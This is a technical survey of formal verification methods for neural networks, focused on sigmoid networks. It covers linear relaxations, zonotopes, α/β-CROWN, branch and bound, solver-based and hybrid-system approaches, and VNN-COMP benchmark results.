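CROWN works backwards from the output, while another family of methods pushes a geometric set forwards through the layers. The verifier then checks whether the final set meets the specification. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) lists the shapes in use, including intervals, zonotopes, star sets and several kinds of curved set.

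A zonotope describes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of these expressions are exact, and shared unknowns can cancel. For a sigmoid unit, the verifier bounds the curve between two parallel lines and adds a new unknown for the gap between them.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built a verifier called DeepZ on this idea. Its lines run through the two ends of the curve, and their slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at those ends. In the running example, with e₁ standing for x, this gives

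σ(2x) = 0.500 + 0.210e₁ + 0.171e₂
σ(2x−1) = 0.389 + 0.090e₁ + 0.251e₃

The difference is 0.111 + 0.120e₁ + 0.171e₂ − 0.251e₃, which ranges from −0.431 to 0.653. Part of e₁ cancels, so this improves on interval arithmetic, but it still does not prove y > 0.

The bound is weak here because DeepZ's slopes are too shallow, not because of the zonotope itself. If both units used parallel lines of slope 0.1709 in z, e₁ would cancel completely and the range would be 0.047 to 0.298, which would prove the specification. DeepZ's rule ensures that each unit's output range is no wider than in interval arithmetic, but it does not account for how the next layer uses that output.

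A star set also consists of a centre plus multiples of unknowns, but it allows any list of linear conditions on those unknowns. This means the lines around a curve need not be parallel, and there can be more than two. Finding the range of an output requires linear programming, whereas a zonotope needs only addition. *NNV* (2020), which describes a tool that offers both, calls zonotopes very fast but much more conservative than star sets, and recommends zonotopes mainly for very small input regions.

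In the running example, we can add a second lower line for the first unit, the tangent at z = −2. The lower bound on y then rises from 0.017 to 0.035. Adding more tangents raises the bound further, but never above 0.047.

Curved sets follow the sigmoid more closely but take longer to compute. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that two methods based on curved sets each took about 40 times as long as a zonotope method on a small random sigmoid network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

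### Tuning the lines

A single well-chosen lower line can also reach 0.047, the limit that a star set approaches with more and more tangents. The line in the one-pass proof, 0.4726 + 0.2040z, touches the curve at z = −0.917 and z = 2. The resulting bound on y is 0.15 at z = 2 but only 0.017 at z = −2. Only the lowest value of this bound counts, so we tilt the line to raise its left end. The best slope is 0.1709, the same as that of the upper line for the second unit. The tangent with this slope is 0.4363 + 0.1709z, and subtracting the upper line leaves 0.047 for every z.

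The tuned line gives a better bound than the original one, even though it is farther from the curve on average. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found the same effect in a network with two hidden sigmoid units. The lines that enclosed the least area gave an output range of −0.079 to 6.073, which did not prove that the output was positive. Tangents at the ends of each curve's input range fitted the curves much less closely but gave an output range of 0.177 to 5.817, which proved it. They also compared three rules for choosing lines on 20 networks, and none was best on all of them. They concluded that the quality of a line depends on the whole network, and that finding the best set of lines is in general a hard optimisation problem.

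α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for good lines by gradient search. It starts with CROWN's lines, calculates how the final bound would change if each slope changed slightly, and adjusts all the slopes together. Every line it considers is valid, so the search can stop at any point and still have a sound bound. For a ReLU unit this is easy to arrange, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. A sigmoid's line also has to move up or down when its slope changes, or it would cut through the curve.

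Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, found a formula for this movement. For a tangent of slope α, let

t = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1)

where arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The sigmoid has slope α at z = −t and z = t, so the lower tangent has intercept σ(−t) + αt and the upper one has σ(t) − αt. With α = 0.1709, t is 1.273 and the lower intercept is 0.4363, as in the tuned line above. Their method, α-sig, adjusts only the slopes, keeps each within the limits set by the unit's range, and calculates the intercepts from the formula.

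On random networks with four sigmoid layers and 500 or 1,000 units per layer, α-sig's bounds were consistently tighter than α-CROWN's, but only by about 1% or less. With five or ten units per layer, they ranged from 28% tighter to 33% looser. α-sig was 8 to 360 times faster, with the largest speedups on the smallest networks. Its bounds were probably looser in some cases because it took the ranges of z from plain interval arithmetic, while α-CROWN calculated better ones. Random weights may not behave like trained ones, so these figures do not measure how much α-sig would help on a real verification problem.

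Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a method that works for almost any activation function. To find an upper line of slope m, they calculate the largest value of f(z) − mz on the range and use it as the intercept. For a sigmoid, this maximum can occur only at the ends of the range or where the slope of the curve equals m, so they need to check at most four points. For functions without such a shortcut, they first enclose the curve between chains of short straight segments and work with those.

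Their results also show what tuning costs. They tried to prove local robustness for 100 digit images on a trained sigmoid network labelled 6×500.

| Method | Images proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, starting lines | 27 | 16 seconds |
| α-CROWN, after tuning | 33 | 3,185 seconds |
| Kern and colleagues, starting lines | 29 | 205 seconds |
| Kern and colleagues, after tuning | 33 | 4,966 seconds |

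Tuning made α-CROWN take about 200 times as long and prove six more images. After tuning, the new recipe did no better than α-CROWN on this network, and it was slower. It helped far more with functions for which nobody had worked out good lines by hand. For z·tanh(z), it proved 86 images on one convolutional network, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) rewrote α-CROWN in C++ as Luna and compared it with auto_LiRPA, the standard Python version. Across 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition, Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five (by at most about 10%), the same on four and slightly wider on two. One reason for the narrower ranges may be that Luna never lets a hidden unit's range widen during tuning. Luna was typically two to three times as fast on a graphics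 processor, although much of the difference on small networks was start-up time, which fell from 4.8 seconds to 0.5.

All 11 sets use ReLU networks. Luna can handle sigmoid units, but only with CROWN's fixed lines, so these gains do not yet apply to tuned sigmoid bounds. LeCates and Wu also rule out the chord whenever a unit's range includes zero. The second unit of the running example shows that this is stricter than necessary.

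The table compares the methods on the running example.

| Method | Range of y for x from −1 to 1 | Proves y > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.612 to 0.833 | no |
| Zonotope with DeepZ's slopes | −0.431 to 0.653 | no |
| CROWN's fixed lines | 0.017 to 0.331 | yes |
| Best possible lines | 0.047 to 0.259 | yes |
| True range | 0.072 to 0.245 | |

The specification y > 0.05 is true on this interval, but no choice or number of lines can prove it in one pass if we enclose each unit separately. On the wider interval from −1.5 to 1.5, even the best lines give a lower bound of −0.054, so they cannot prove y > 0. In such cases, the verifier has to describe several units together or split the problem into smaller pieces.

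## What does a verifier do when its first bounds are too loose?

The bounding methods described so far all give tighter bounds when the input region is smaller. If the first bounds are too loose to show whether the specification holds, a verifier can split the region in two and bound each half separately. The specification holds on the whole region if it holds on both halves.

### Branch and bound

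Computer scientists call this strategy branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a piece off the list and calculate a lower bound on the output over it.
2. If the bound meets the specification, discard the piece.
3. If not, run the network on one or more inputs from the piece. If an output breaks the specification, stop and report that input as a counterexample.
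4. Otherwise, split the piece in two and add both parts to the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the specification.

We can try this on the running example, y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1), using only interval arithmetic. On a piece from x = a to x = b, the first unit is at least σ(2a) and the second is at most σ(2b−1), so y is at least σ(2a) − σ(2b−1). This lower bound is positive exactly when b − a < 0.5. Splitting [−1, 1] into four equal pieces is not quite enough, because each piece is 0.5 wide and has a lower bound of exactly 0. Five equal pieces are enough. Repeated halving goes from a width of 0.5 to 0.25, so it needs eight pieces and calculates 15 bounds in total.

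A verifier that uses well-chosen lines instead of intervals needs only one cut, at x = 0, to settle both of the specifications that no lines could prove in one pass.

| Specification | Best bound in one pass | Best bound after one cut | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > 0.05 for x from −1 to 1 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| y > 0 for x from −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.054 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The same cut also proves that y > 0.07 on the original interval. The simple method based on a Lipschitz constant needed about 563 cells to prove this.

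Branch and bound also finds the spike that thousands of random tests can miss. In the spiked network, the two steep units cancel outside the window from 0.300 to 0.301, so the verifier soon proves every piece wholly outside it using interval bounds. The piece that contains the window stays unsettled because each steep unit can take any value from 0 to 1 there, so the verifier keeps halving it. If the verifier runs the network at the midpoint of each unsettled piece, it tests x = 0.3008, inside the window, after examining at most 25 pieces.

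A verifier can sometimes do better than the midpoint by trying the input where the linear lower bound is lowest, as Li, Song and Li (2026) do in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. Finding this input takes almost no extra work, because the verifier just sets each input variable to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. In the running example, the one-pass bound is lowest at x = −1. If the specification is y > 0.1, that input is a real counterexample, with an output of 0.072. If the specification is y > 0.05, the bound at x = −1 is only 0.017, but the actual output satisfies the specification. Researchers call such an input a spurious counterexample.

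### Splitting hidden units

Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2^784 pieces. For networks with many inputs, verifiers therefore usually split on a hidden unit. One piece contains the inputs for which the unit's weighted sum z is above some value, and the other contains the rest.

Splitting a ReLU unit at 0 removes its relaxation error, because the unit is linear on each side. The verifier can skip any unit whose bounds show it is always on or always off, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains. Once the verifier has split all the others, only linear pieces remain, so the search is certain to end.

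A sigmoid unit stays curved however often the verifier splits its input range. Each split reduces the gap between the curve and its linear bounds but never removes it, so the search may never end if the margin is zero.

### Making use of a split

Splitting on a hidden unit restricts the inputs in each piece, but ordinary bound propagation cannot use this restriction when it bounds the other units. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, p and q, each between −1 and 1. Splitting one unit may leave a piece in which p − q ≥ 0. Bound propagation would still let p and q take any values in that range, including p = −1 and q = 1.

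Their method, β-CROWN, builds the restriction into the bound. Suppose the backward pass for this piece arrives at y ≥ p − q + 0.5. Over all values of p and q, the right-hand side can be as low as −1.5. But p − q is never negative inside the piece, so we can subtract β(p − q) for any β ≥ 0 and the inequality remains true:

y ≥ (1 − β)(p − q) + 0.5

With β = 0 this gives the old bound of −1.5. With β = 0.5 the bound is −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, the best possible from this line. β is a Lagrange multiplier. β-CROWN has one multiplier for each split and adjusts them all by gradient search, together with the slopes of the lines. As with the slopes, every choice of β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

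Some combinations of splits contradict each other and leave a piece with no inputs. CROWN cannot detect this, so CROWN with splitting is not complete even for ReLU networks. In β-CROWN, the bound on an empty piece rises without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the piece. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Earlier verifiers got the same effect by running a linear programming solver on each piece, which was up to a thousand times slower.

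If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the current pieces is still a valid bound for the whole region, and it is usually tighter than the first one.

### Where to cut a curve

Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid has no obvious point at which to split its input range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method that can split sigmoids and many other functions. Like β-CROWN, it uses multipliers to include the split constraints when computing bounds.

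To choose the cut, GenBaB minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Suppose z ranges from −2 to 10. With CROWN's fixed lines, and with tangents at the midpoint wherever any tangent is allowed, we get these areas:

| Cut at z = | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 |
| 4 (the middle) | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | 0.61 |

The sigmoid is nearly flat beyond 2.5, so one pair of lines fits that part well. A cut at 0 leaves a long piece with both a steep part and a flat part. GenBaB calculates the best cuts in advance for a grid of ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network. During verification, GenBaB looks up the cuts for the closest range.

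The verifier must also choose which unit to split. Recalculating the bounds for every split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates the result. For each candidate unit, it works out the new lines on both sides of the cut and how they change the bound in terms of that unit's z. It then replaces z with stored lines that express z directly in terms of the network's inputs, which skips the layers in between.

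For sigmoids, which unit was split mattered much more than where it was split. Shi and colleagues tried to prove local robustness for 400 hard cases on four sigmoid networks. Their tool proved 126 without splitting, and 138 when it split in the middle and used an older rule for choosing the unit. A new rule for choosing the unit raised this to 193, and precomputed cuts added three more.

### Which recent ideas work for sigmoids?

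Most recent research on branching uses ReLU networks, and some of its ideas depend on a unit being either on or off. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record combinations of on and off units that proved impossible and reuse them in later queries about related problems. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to train a rule for choosing the next ReLU. Neither method has a direct equivalent for a sigmoid, which has no on and off states.

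*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries out several splits, and further splits after those, before committing to one. One of its two implementations scores a split by how many other units it fixes as on or off, which again makes sense only for ReLU. The other scores a split by how much it improves the bounds, which could also work for sigmoids, although the paper sets out its method for ReLU.

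The method of Li and colleagues might carry over too. It splits the unit whose lines are farthest from the true function at the spurious counterexample. In their example, one ReLU unit has a range from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the first unit's z is 8, where its upper line is 1 too high, and the second unit's z is 0, where its upper line is 2 too high. Splitting the second unit therefore removes more of the error, whereas a rule based on width would split the first. We can measure the same gap for a sigmoid, but Li and colleagues consider only ReLU networks.

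*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) study the order in which to examine the pieces, again only for ReLU networks. A good order helps only when the specification is false or time runs out, because a full proof requires verifying every piece.

Besides GenBaB, at least two approaches explicitly cover sigmoids. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a refinement method for all S-shaped functions, which uses spurious counterexamples to decide where to tighten the approximation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) select a few units using the rules for choosing a split, then bound those units jointly instead of splitting them. Joint bounds can be tighter than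 any set of separate bounds, but calculating them for every unit takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz's formulation allows any activation function.

### The first verifier

Refining an approximation after a spurious counterexample goes back to the first verifier for neural networks, which handled sigmoid networks. Pulina and Tacchella published it in 2010 in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, and *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the seminal contribution to the field.

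The tool NeVer verifies fully connected networks with one hidden layer. It divides the sigmoid's input axis into cells of width p and replaces the curve with a row of boxes. Since the slope of σ is at most 1/4, the curve rises by at most p/4 within a cell, so a box of that height can contain it. A solver called HySAT then checks whether any combination of boxes can violate the specification. If none can, the real network is safe as well. If HySAT finds a counterexample, NeVer runs the real network on it. If the real network doesn't violate the specification on that input, the counterexample is spurious, and NeVer shrinks p and starts again.

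In the running example, boxes of width 0.5 are too coarse to prove that y > 0. At x = −1, their bounds include outputs below 0, although the true output is 0.072. Boxes of width 0.25 are small enough to prove it.

NeVer uses a spurious counterexample only as a signal to refine, and it refines every unit equally. Later methods save work by refining only where the error matters.

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from six joint angles. All 141 training examples had positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the typical error on examples left out of training was 0.024 metres. NeVer still found joint angles for which the prediction was more than 0.55 metres from the centre. It then took 11 rounds and about six seconds to prove that the prediction is never more than 0.575 metres from the centre. Proving a limit of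 0.6 metres took only one round, because coarser boxes were precise enough for the larger margin.

They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training set, because these mark places where the network is close to breaking the specification. This produced safer networks.

### Solvers that reason backwards

iSAT (HySAT's successor) and a later solver, dReal, can work with the sigmoid directly. They keep a range for every quantity in the query and use each condition to narrow the ranges, forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs.

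For the running example, the query is whether any x from −1 to 1 gives y ≤ 0, which means σ(2x) ≤ σ(2x−1). The right-hand side is at most σ(1), so the left-hand side must be too. That requires 2x ≤ 1, or x ≤ 0.5. Similarly, the left-hand side is at least σ(−2), so 2x − 1 ≥ −2 and x ≥ −0.5. This first round halves the range of x. A second round with the new range leaves only x = 0, which fails because σ(0) = 0.5 is greater than σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. No input satisfies the query, which proves y > 0 without splitting. In larger networks, the ranges usually stop narrowing before the query is resolved, and the solver then splits a range and continues on each part.

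dReal gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input breaks the specification, and this answer is exact. "δ-satisfiable" means that some input would break it if we relaxed every condition by a small amount δ, which the user chooses. The second answer may be a false alarm, so the user should run the network on the input that dReal reports.

The specification y > 0.07 is true with a margin of 0.0018. With δ = 0.01, dReal may raise a false alarm at x = −1, because the output there is 0.072 and the relaxed query accepts any output up to 0.08. With δ = 0.0001, dReal must answer "unsatisfiable". The relaxation applies to every condition, including the equation for each unit, so small errors can add up to a large one in the output of a deep network.

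### The sigmoid as a moving point

Engineers had tools for proving properties of moving machines long before they needed to verify neural networks. Verisig, the method of Ivanov and colleagues, turns a sigmoid network into something that these tools can handle. For a unit with weighted sum z, let

g(t) = σ(t·z)

At time t = 0 this is always 0.5, and at t = 1 it is σ(z). In between, it obeys the differential equation

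dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g)

The right-hand side now contains only products and no exponential. In the running example at x = −1, the first unit has z = −2. Its g starts at 0.5 and falls, at a rate of 0.5 at first and then more slowly, to 0.119 at t = 1.

Verisig treats each layer as a stage that lasts from t = 0 to t = 1. At the end of a stage, the system calculates the next layer's weighted sums from the current layer's outputs, then resets every g to 0.5 and t to 0. This makes the network a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden switches. An existing tool, Flow*, then calculates a set that contains every path the system can take from the given inputs.

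The translation is exact, so the only approximation error comes from the enclosures that Flow* calculates. If the network controls a machine, the same system can include the machine's equations of motion. Ivanov and colleagues studied a controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units that drives an underpowered car up a hill. They wanted to prove that it scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The controller behaves so differently across this range that they divided the range into 13 pieces by hand, and each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. Flow* verified 12 of the pieces. In the remaining piece, from −0.6 to −0.59, they found a real counterexample, a start at −0.6 with a score of 88.

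### Replacing the curve with straight segments

A verifier can also replace each sigmoid with a chain of straight segments. A mixed-integer programming solver can then find the exact lowest output of this approximate, piecewise-linear network. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and indicate which segment each unit is on, and the solver runs its own branch and bound over them.

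The result describes the approximate network, so the verifier has to widen the bounds by the maximum approximation error before applying them to the real one. Suppose we replace both sigmoids in the running example with chords between whole-number values of z. The approximate network's highest output is 0.231, which satisfies the specification y < 0.24, but the real network violates it with an output of 0.245 at x = 1/4. Each chord can be off by at most 0.0121, and the output combines two units, so the total error is at most 0.0242. Adding this error to the upper bound shows that y is at most about 0.256, which leaves y < 0.24 undecided. Subtracting it from the lower bound gives y ≥ 0.047, which proves y > 0.

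In a deeper network, an error in an early layer passes through all the later weights, so the same number of segments can be too many for one unit and too few for another. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove that a weighted sum of the individual units' errors bounds the total error. They then distribute a fixed number of segments among the units to minimise this sum, which is a version of the knapsack problem. This distribution gave consistently narrower output ranges than an even one. Their experiments used networks that learn the shape of each activation function, so they do not show how much a sigmoid network would gain.

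Schwartz and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum of ReLU units can reproduce any chain of line segments. A sigmoid network can therefore be converted into a ReLU network with a small error, and all the ReLU-only branching methods then apply. The conversion adds many units. Even a verifier that is complete for the ReLU network may leave the original specification undecided if the error allowance exceeds the margin.

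Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with mixed-integer programming at similar levels of accuracy. Mixed-integer programming was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### Bounding the probability of failure

Branch and bound can also measure how often a false specification fails. Suppose every x from −1 to 1 is equally likely and the specification is y > 0.1. We cut the interval into 32 equal pieces and bound y on each with interval arithmetic. The bounds show that the specification holds throughout 27 pieces and fails throughout two, but leave three undecided. The probability of failure is therefore between 2/32 (about 6%) and 5/32 (about 16%). The true value is about 10%, and smaller pieces would narrow the range.

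*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to networks with many inputs by splitting on hidden units. For each piece, it calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that an input lies in the piece and meets the specification. The linear bounds show that the specification holds on part of a piece, so the piece does not have to pass or fail as a whole. The method adds up the limits over all the pieces, then splits the piece with the widest gap between its limits. It stops when the totals show whether the overall probability reaches the required level, such as 99.9%.

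If the method can calculate the probabilities exactly, these bounds carry no risk of an unlucky sample, unlike a statistical bound from random tests. The exact calculation is easy when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the method may have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which brings back some of that risk. The result holds only for the input distribution that the user specifies.

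Wang and Tsiotras state that their method works with general activation functions, but their proof that it always reaches an answer covers only ReLU networks, with an extension to other piecewise linear activation functions. For a sigmoid network, the bounds are still sound at every stage, so a user can stop at any point and keep the range of probabilities reached so far.

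## How large a network can be verified, and at what cost?

The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound, proved all 18 specifications for an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases. It proved only 123 of 200 for two other image classifiers with at most about 76,000 weights and biases each, according to Ladner and colleagues. The cost also depends on how many inputs can vary and how far, the shape of the network, and the margin.

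### From a few units to ACAS Xu

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella's NeVer took about six seconds to prove a limit on the output of a sigmoid network with six inputs and one hidden layer. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote that dedicated tools had still handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their solver, Reluplex, verified networks with 300 ReLU units in six layers.

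Those networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with about 13,000 weights and biases. Each network's five inputs describe the relative position and heading of two aircraft and their speeds. Each of its five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Another specification took about 50 hours on a single network.

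VNN-COMP still uses the ten original ACAS Xu specifications, which make 186 problems, each with a 116-second time limit. In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186. PyRAT proved the clear-of-conflict specification in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network, not counting start-up time.

Better hardware explains part of this improvement, since all three tools ran on a computer with a graphics card. But nnenum, which uses only ordinary processors, also solved all 186 problems the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The task is now routine enough that MathWorks' documentation includes a worked example for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, available since release R2026a.

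### How the competition works

VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison of verifiers. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports eight teams. Eight also entered in 2025, although one withdrew, and 13 tools took part in 2026.

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Researchers propose sets of related problems, called benchmarks, and choose the time limits. These should add up to no more than six hours per benchmark. Every team picks one of three types of computer that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and a graphics card. Any correct answer within the time limit earns the same points, however long it takes. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

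A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025, and 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks in 2026. A tool that used all the time allowed on the 2026 regular track would have run for 132 hours.

| Tool | 2025 regular track (maximum 1,600) | 2026 regular track (maximum 2,400) |
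|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | – | 0 |

In both years, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on a graphics card with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

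Teams may adjust their tools to each benchmark, so a user with a new problem could get worse results than these. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, shows roughly what is possible without special effort. In 2026 it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular problems, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Most of the extra work in a full verifier therefore goes into proving true specifications.

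### How many problems the best tool solves

α,β-CROWN solved every problem in 16 of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 and in 19 of the 30 in 2026. The table gives its results on the benchmarks that it did not solve completely in both years.

| Benchmark | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Image classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 87.5% | 88.5% |
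| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera (MetaRoom) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Power-grid settings (ml4acopf) | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Networks rewritten to be harder to verify (ReluSplitter) | 77.7% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, with weights mostly limited to 1 and −1 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Object detector (YOLO) | 84.7% | 91.7% |
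| Image generators (cGAN) | 100% | 95.2% |
| Networks with planted counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 100% | 98.3% |
| Classifiers trained to be provable, hard cases | – | 63.3% |

Differences between 2025 and 2026 do not measure progress precisely, because many of the problems changed. ReluSplitter, for example, went from 220 problems to 120. Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

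The percentages also depend heavily on how the proposers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100 they removed every image that basic CROWN could verify, so 80% is the success rate on the harder images only. For the last benchmark in the table, Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it solved 95%. He then picked 60 problems, deliberately including a large share of slow and unsolved ones, and the same tool solved 63% of those in the competition. The 2,994 problems that ran out of time in his first test used more than 800 hours of computing in total.

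The CORA benchmark is the most informative for fully connected networks. Its networks take small images as input and have seven layers of 250 ReLU units. Each problem has a 30-second limit, which the proposers chose to encourage fast verification. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of the 180 specifications. It proved 25 of the other 53 and left 28 undecided, some of which might be settled with longer time limits.

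### Results for sigmoid networks

Ladner and colleagues list sigmoid units in four benchmarks and tanh units in none. Some entrants cannot handle either function. Bright, for example, supports only ReLU networks.

| Benchmark with sigmoid units | Problems | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits under a simulated shear (dist_shift) | 72 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
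| Database and video-streaming predictions (nn4sys) | 194 | 100% | 100% | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| Power-grid settings (ml4acopf) | 69 | 91.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% | 58.0% |
| Object detector (YOLO) | 72 | 84.7% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 69.4% |

NNV solved 71 of the 72 YOLO problems in 2025, more than α,β-CROWN. However, NNV may have used its conformal method instead of proving the results.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about networks with only sigmoid units, because all four benchmarks mix sigmoids with ReLU units. In the power-grid benchmark, the part that makes predictions uses only weighted sums and ReLU units. The sigmoids are in a second part, which the proposers added to calculate how badly the predictions violate the physical constraints.

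The digit benchmark is the only one of the four with only fully connected layers, and it has 342,000 to 855,000 weights and biases. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of a fixed image, and only the other eight, which describe the shear, can vary. Six tools solved all 72 problems, and even SuperSimple solved 61.

Studies of purely sigmoid networks report lower success rates. GenBaB proved 196 of the 400 hard specifications in Shi and colleagues' study. In Kern and colleagues' study, α-CROWN proved 33 of 100 specifications using tuned bounding lines without branch and bound. Some of the unproved specifications in both studies may be false.

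In the 2018 experiments with CROWN, calculating bounds took roughly 30% longer for a sigmoid network than for a ReLU network of the same shape.

The computation needed for a complete proof could differ much more between ReLU and sigmoid networks, because splitting a ReLU unit removes its error, while splitting a sigmoid unit only reduces it. The CORA results and those of Shi and colleagues both show a success rate near 50% on the specifications that nobody had refuted, but they can't be used to test this because they involve different networks, images and time limits.

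### What makes a problem expensive

#### Inputs and the size of the region

If only a few inputs can vary, a verifier can split the input region directly into pieces, and a larger network mainly increases the time each piece takes. One 2026 benchmark joins an image generator to an aircraft-taxiing controller, with four inputs and about 203,000 weights and biases. Nine tools solved all 60 of its problems. Another benchmark has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million weights, most of them zero. Five tools solved all 32 of its problems, but one of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling and does not produce proofs.

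Verifiers can handle networks with many inputs if the changes to those inputs are small enough, because the bounds are much tighter on small regions. The classifier with 138 million weights takes 150,528 inputs. Its specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them, with a time limit of about 20 minutes per problem. In the MetaRoom benchmark, where α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems, the networks have up to 7.4 million weights and 5,376 inputs. But the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by 0.00025 degrees, so the 99% success rate does not imply a similar rate for the movements of a real robot.

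#### Width and depth

Kaulen's 60,000 problems directly test the effect of width. They cover three pairs of convolutional ReLU networks, each with a standard and a wider version, with 10,000 problems per network. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds. The allowed change applies to every pixel and is given as a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Images and allowed change | Unsolved, standard network | Unsolved, wider network |
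|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

Extra width more than doubled the number of unsolved problems in the first pair but made no real difference in the second. The second pair also had fewer unsolved problems than the first, despite its larger regions. Each network was trained for its own allowed change, and training for a larger change can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. The standard network for 8/255 classified only 57.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the one trained for 2/255.

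The best evidence on how depth affects verification time is the formula for CROWN's running time, which grows as m²n³ for a network of depth m and width n. Doubling the depth quadruples the time needed to compute one set of bounds, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Depth can increase the total verification time by more than this, because errors in the bounds accumulate across layers and force the verifier to split the problem more often.

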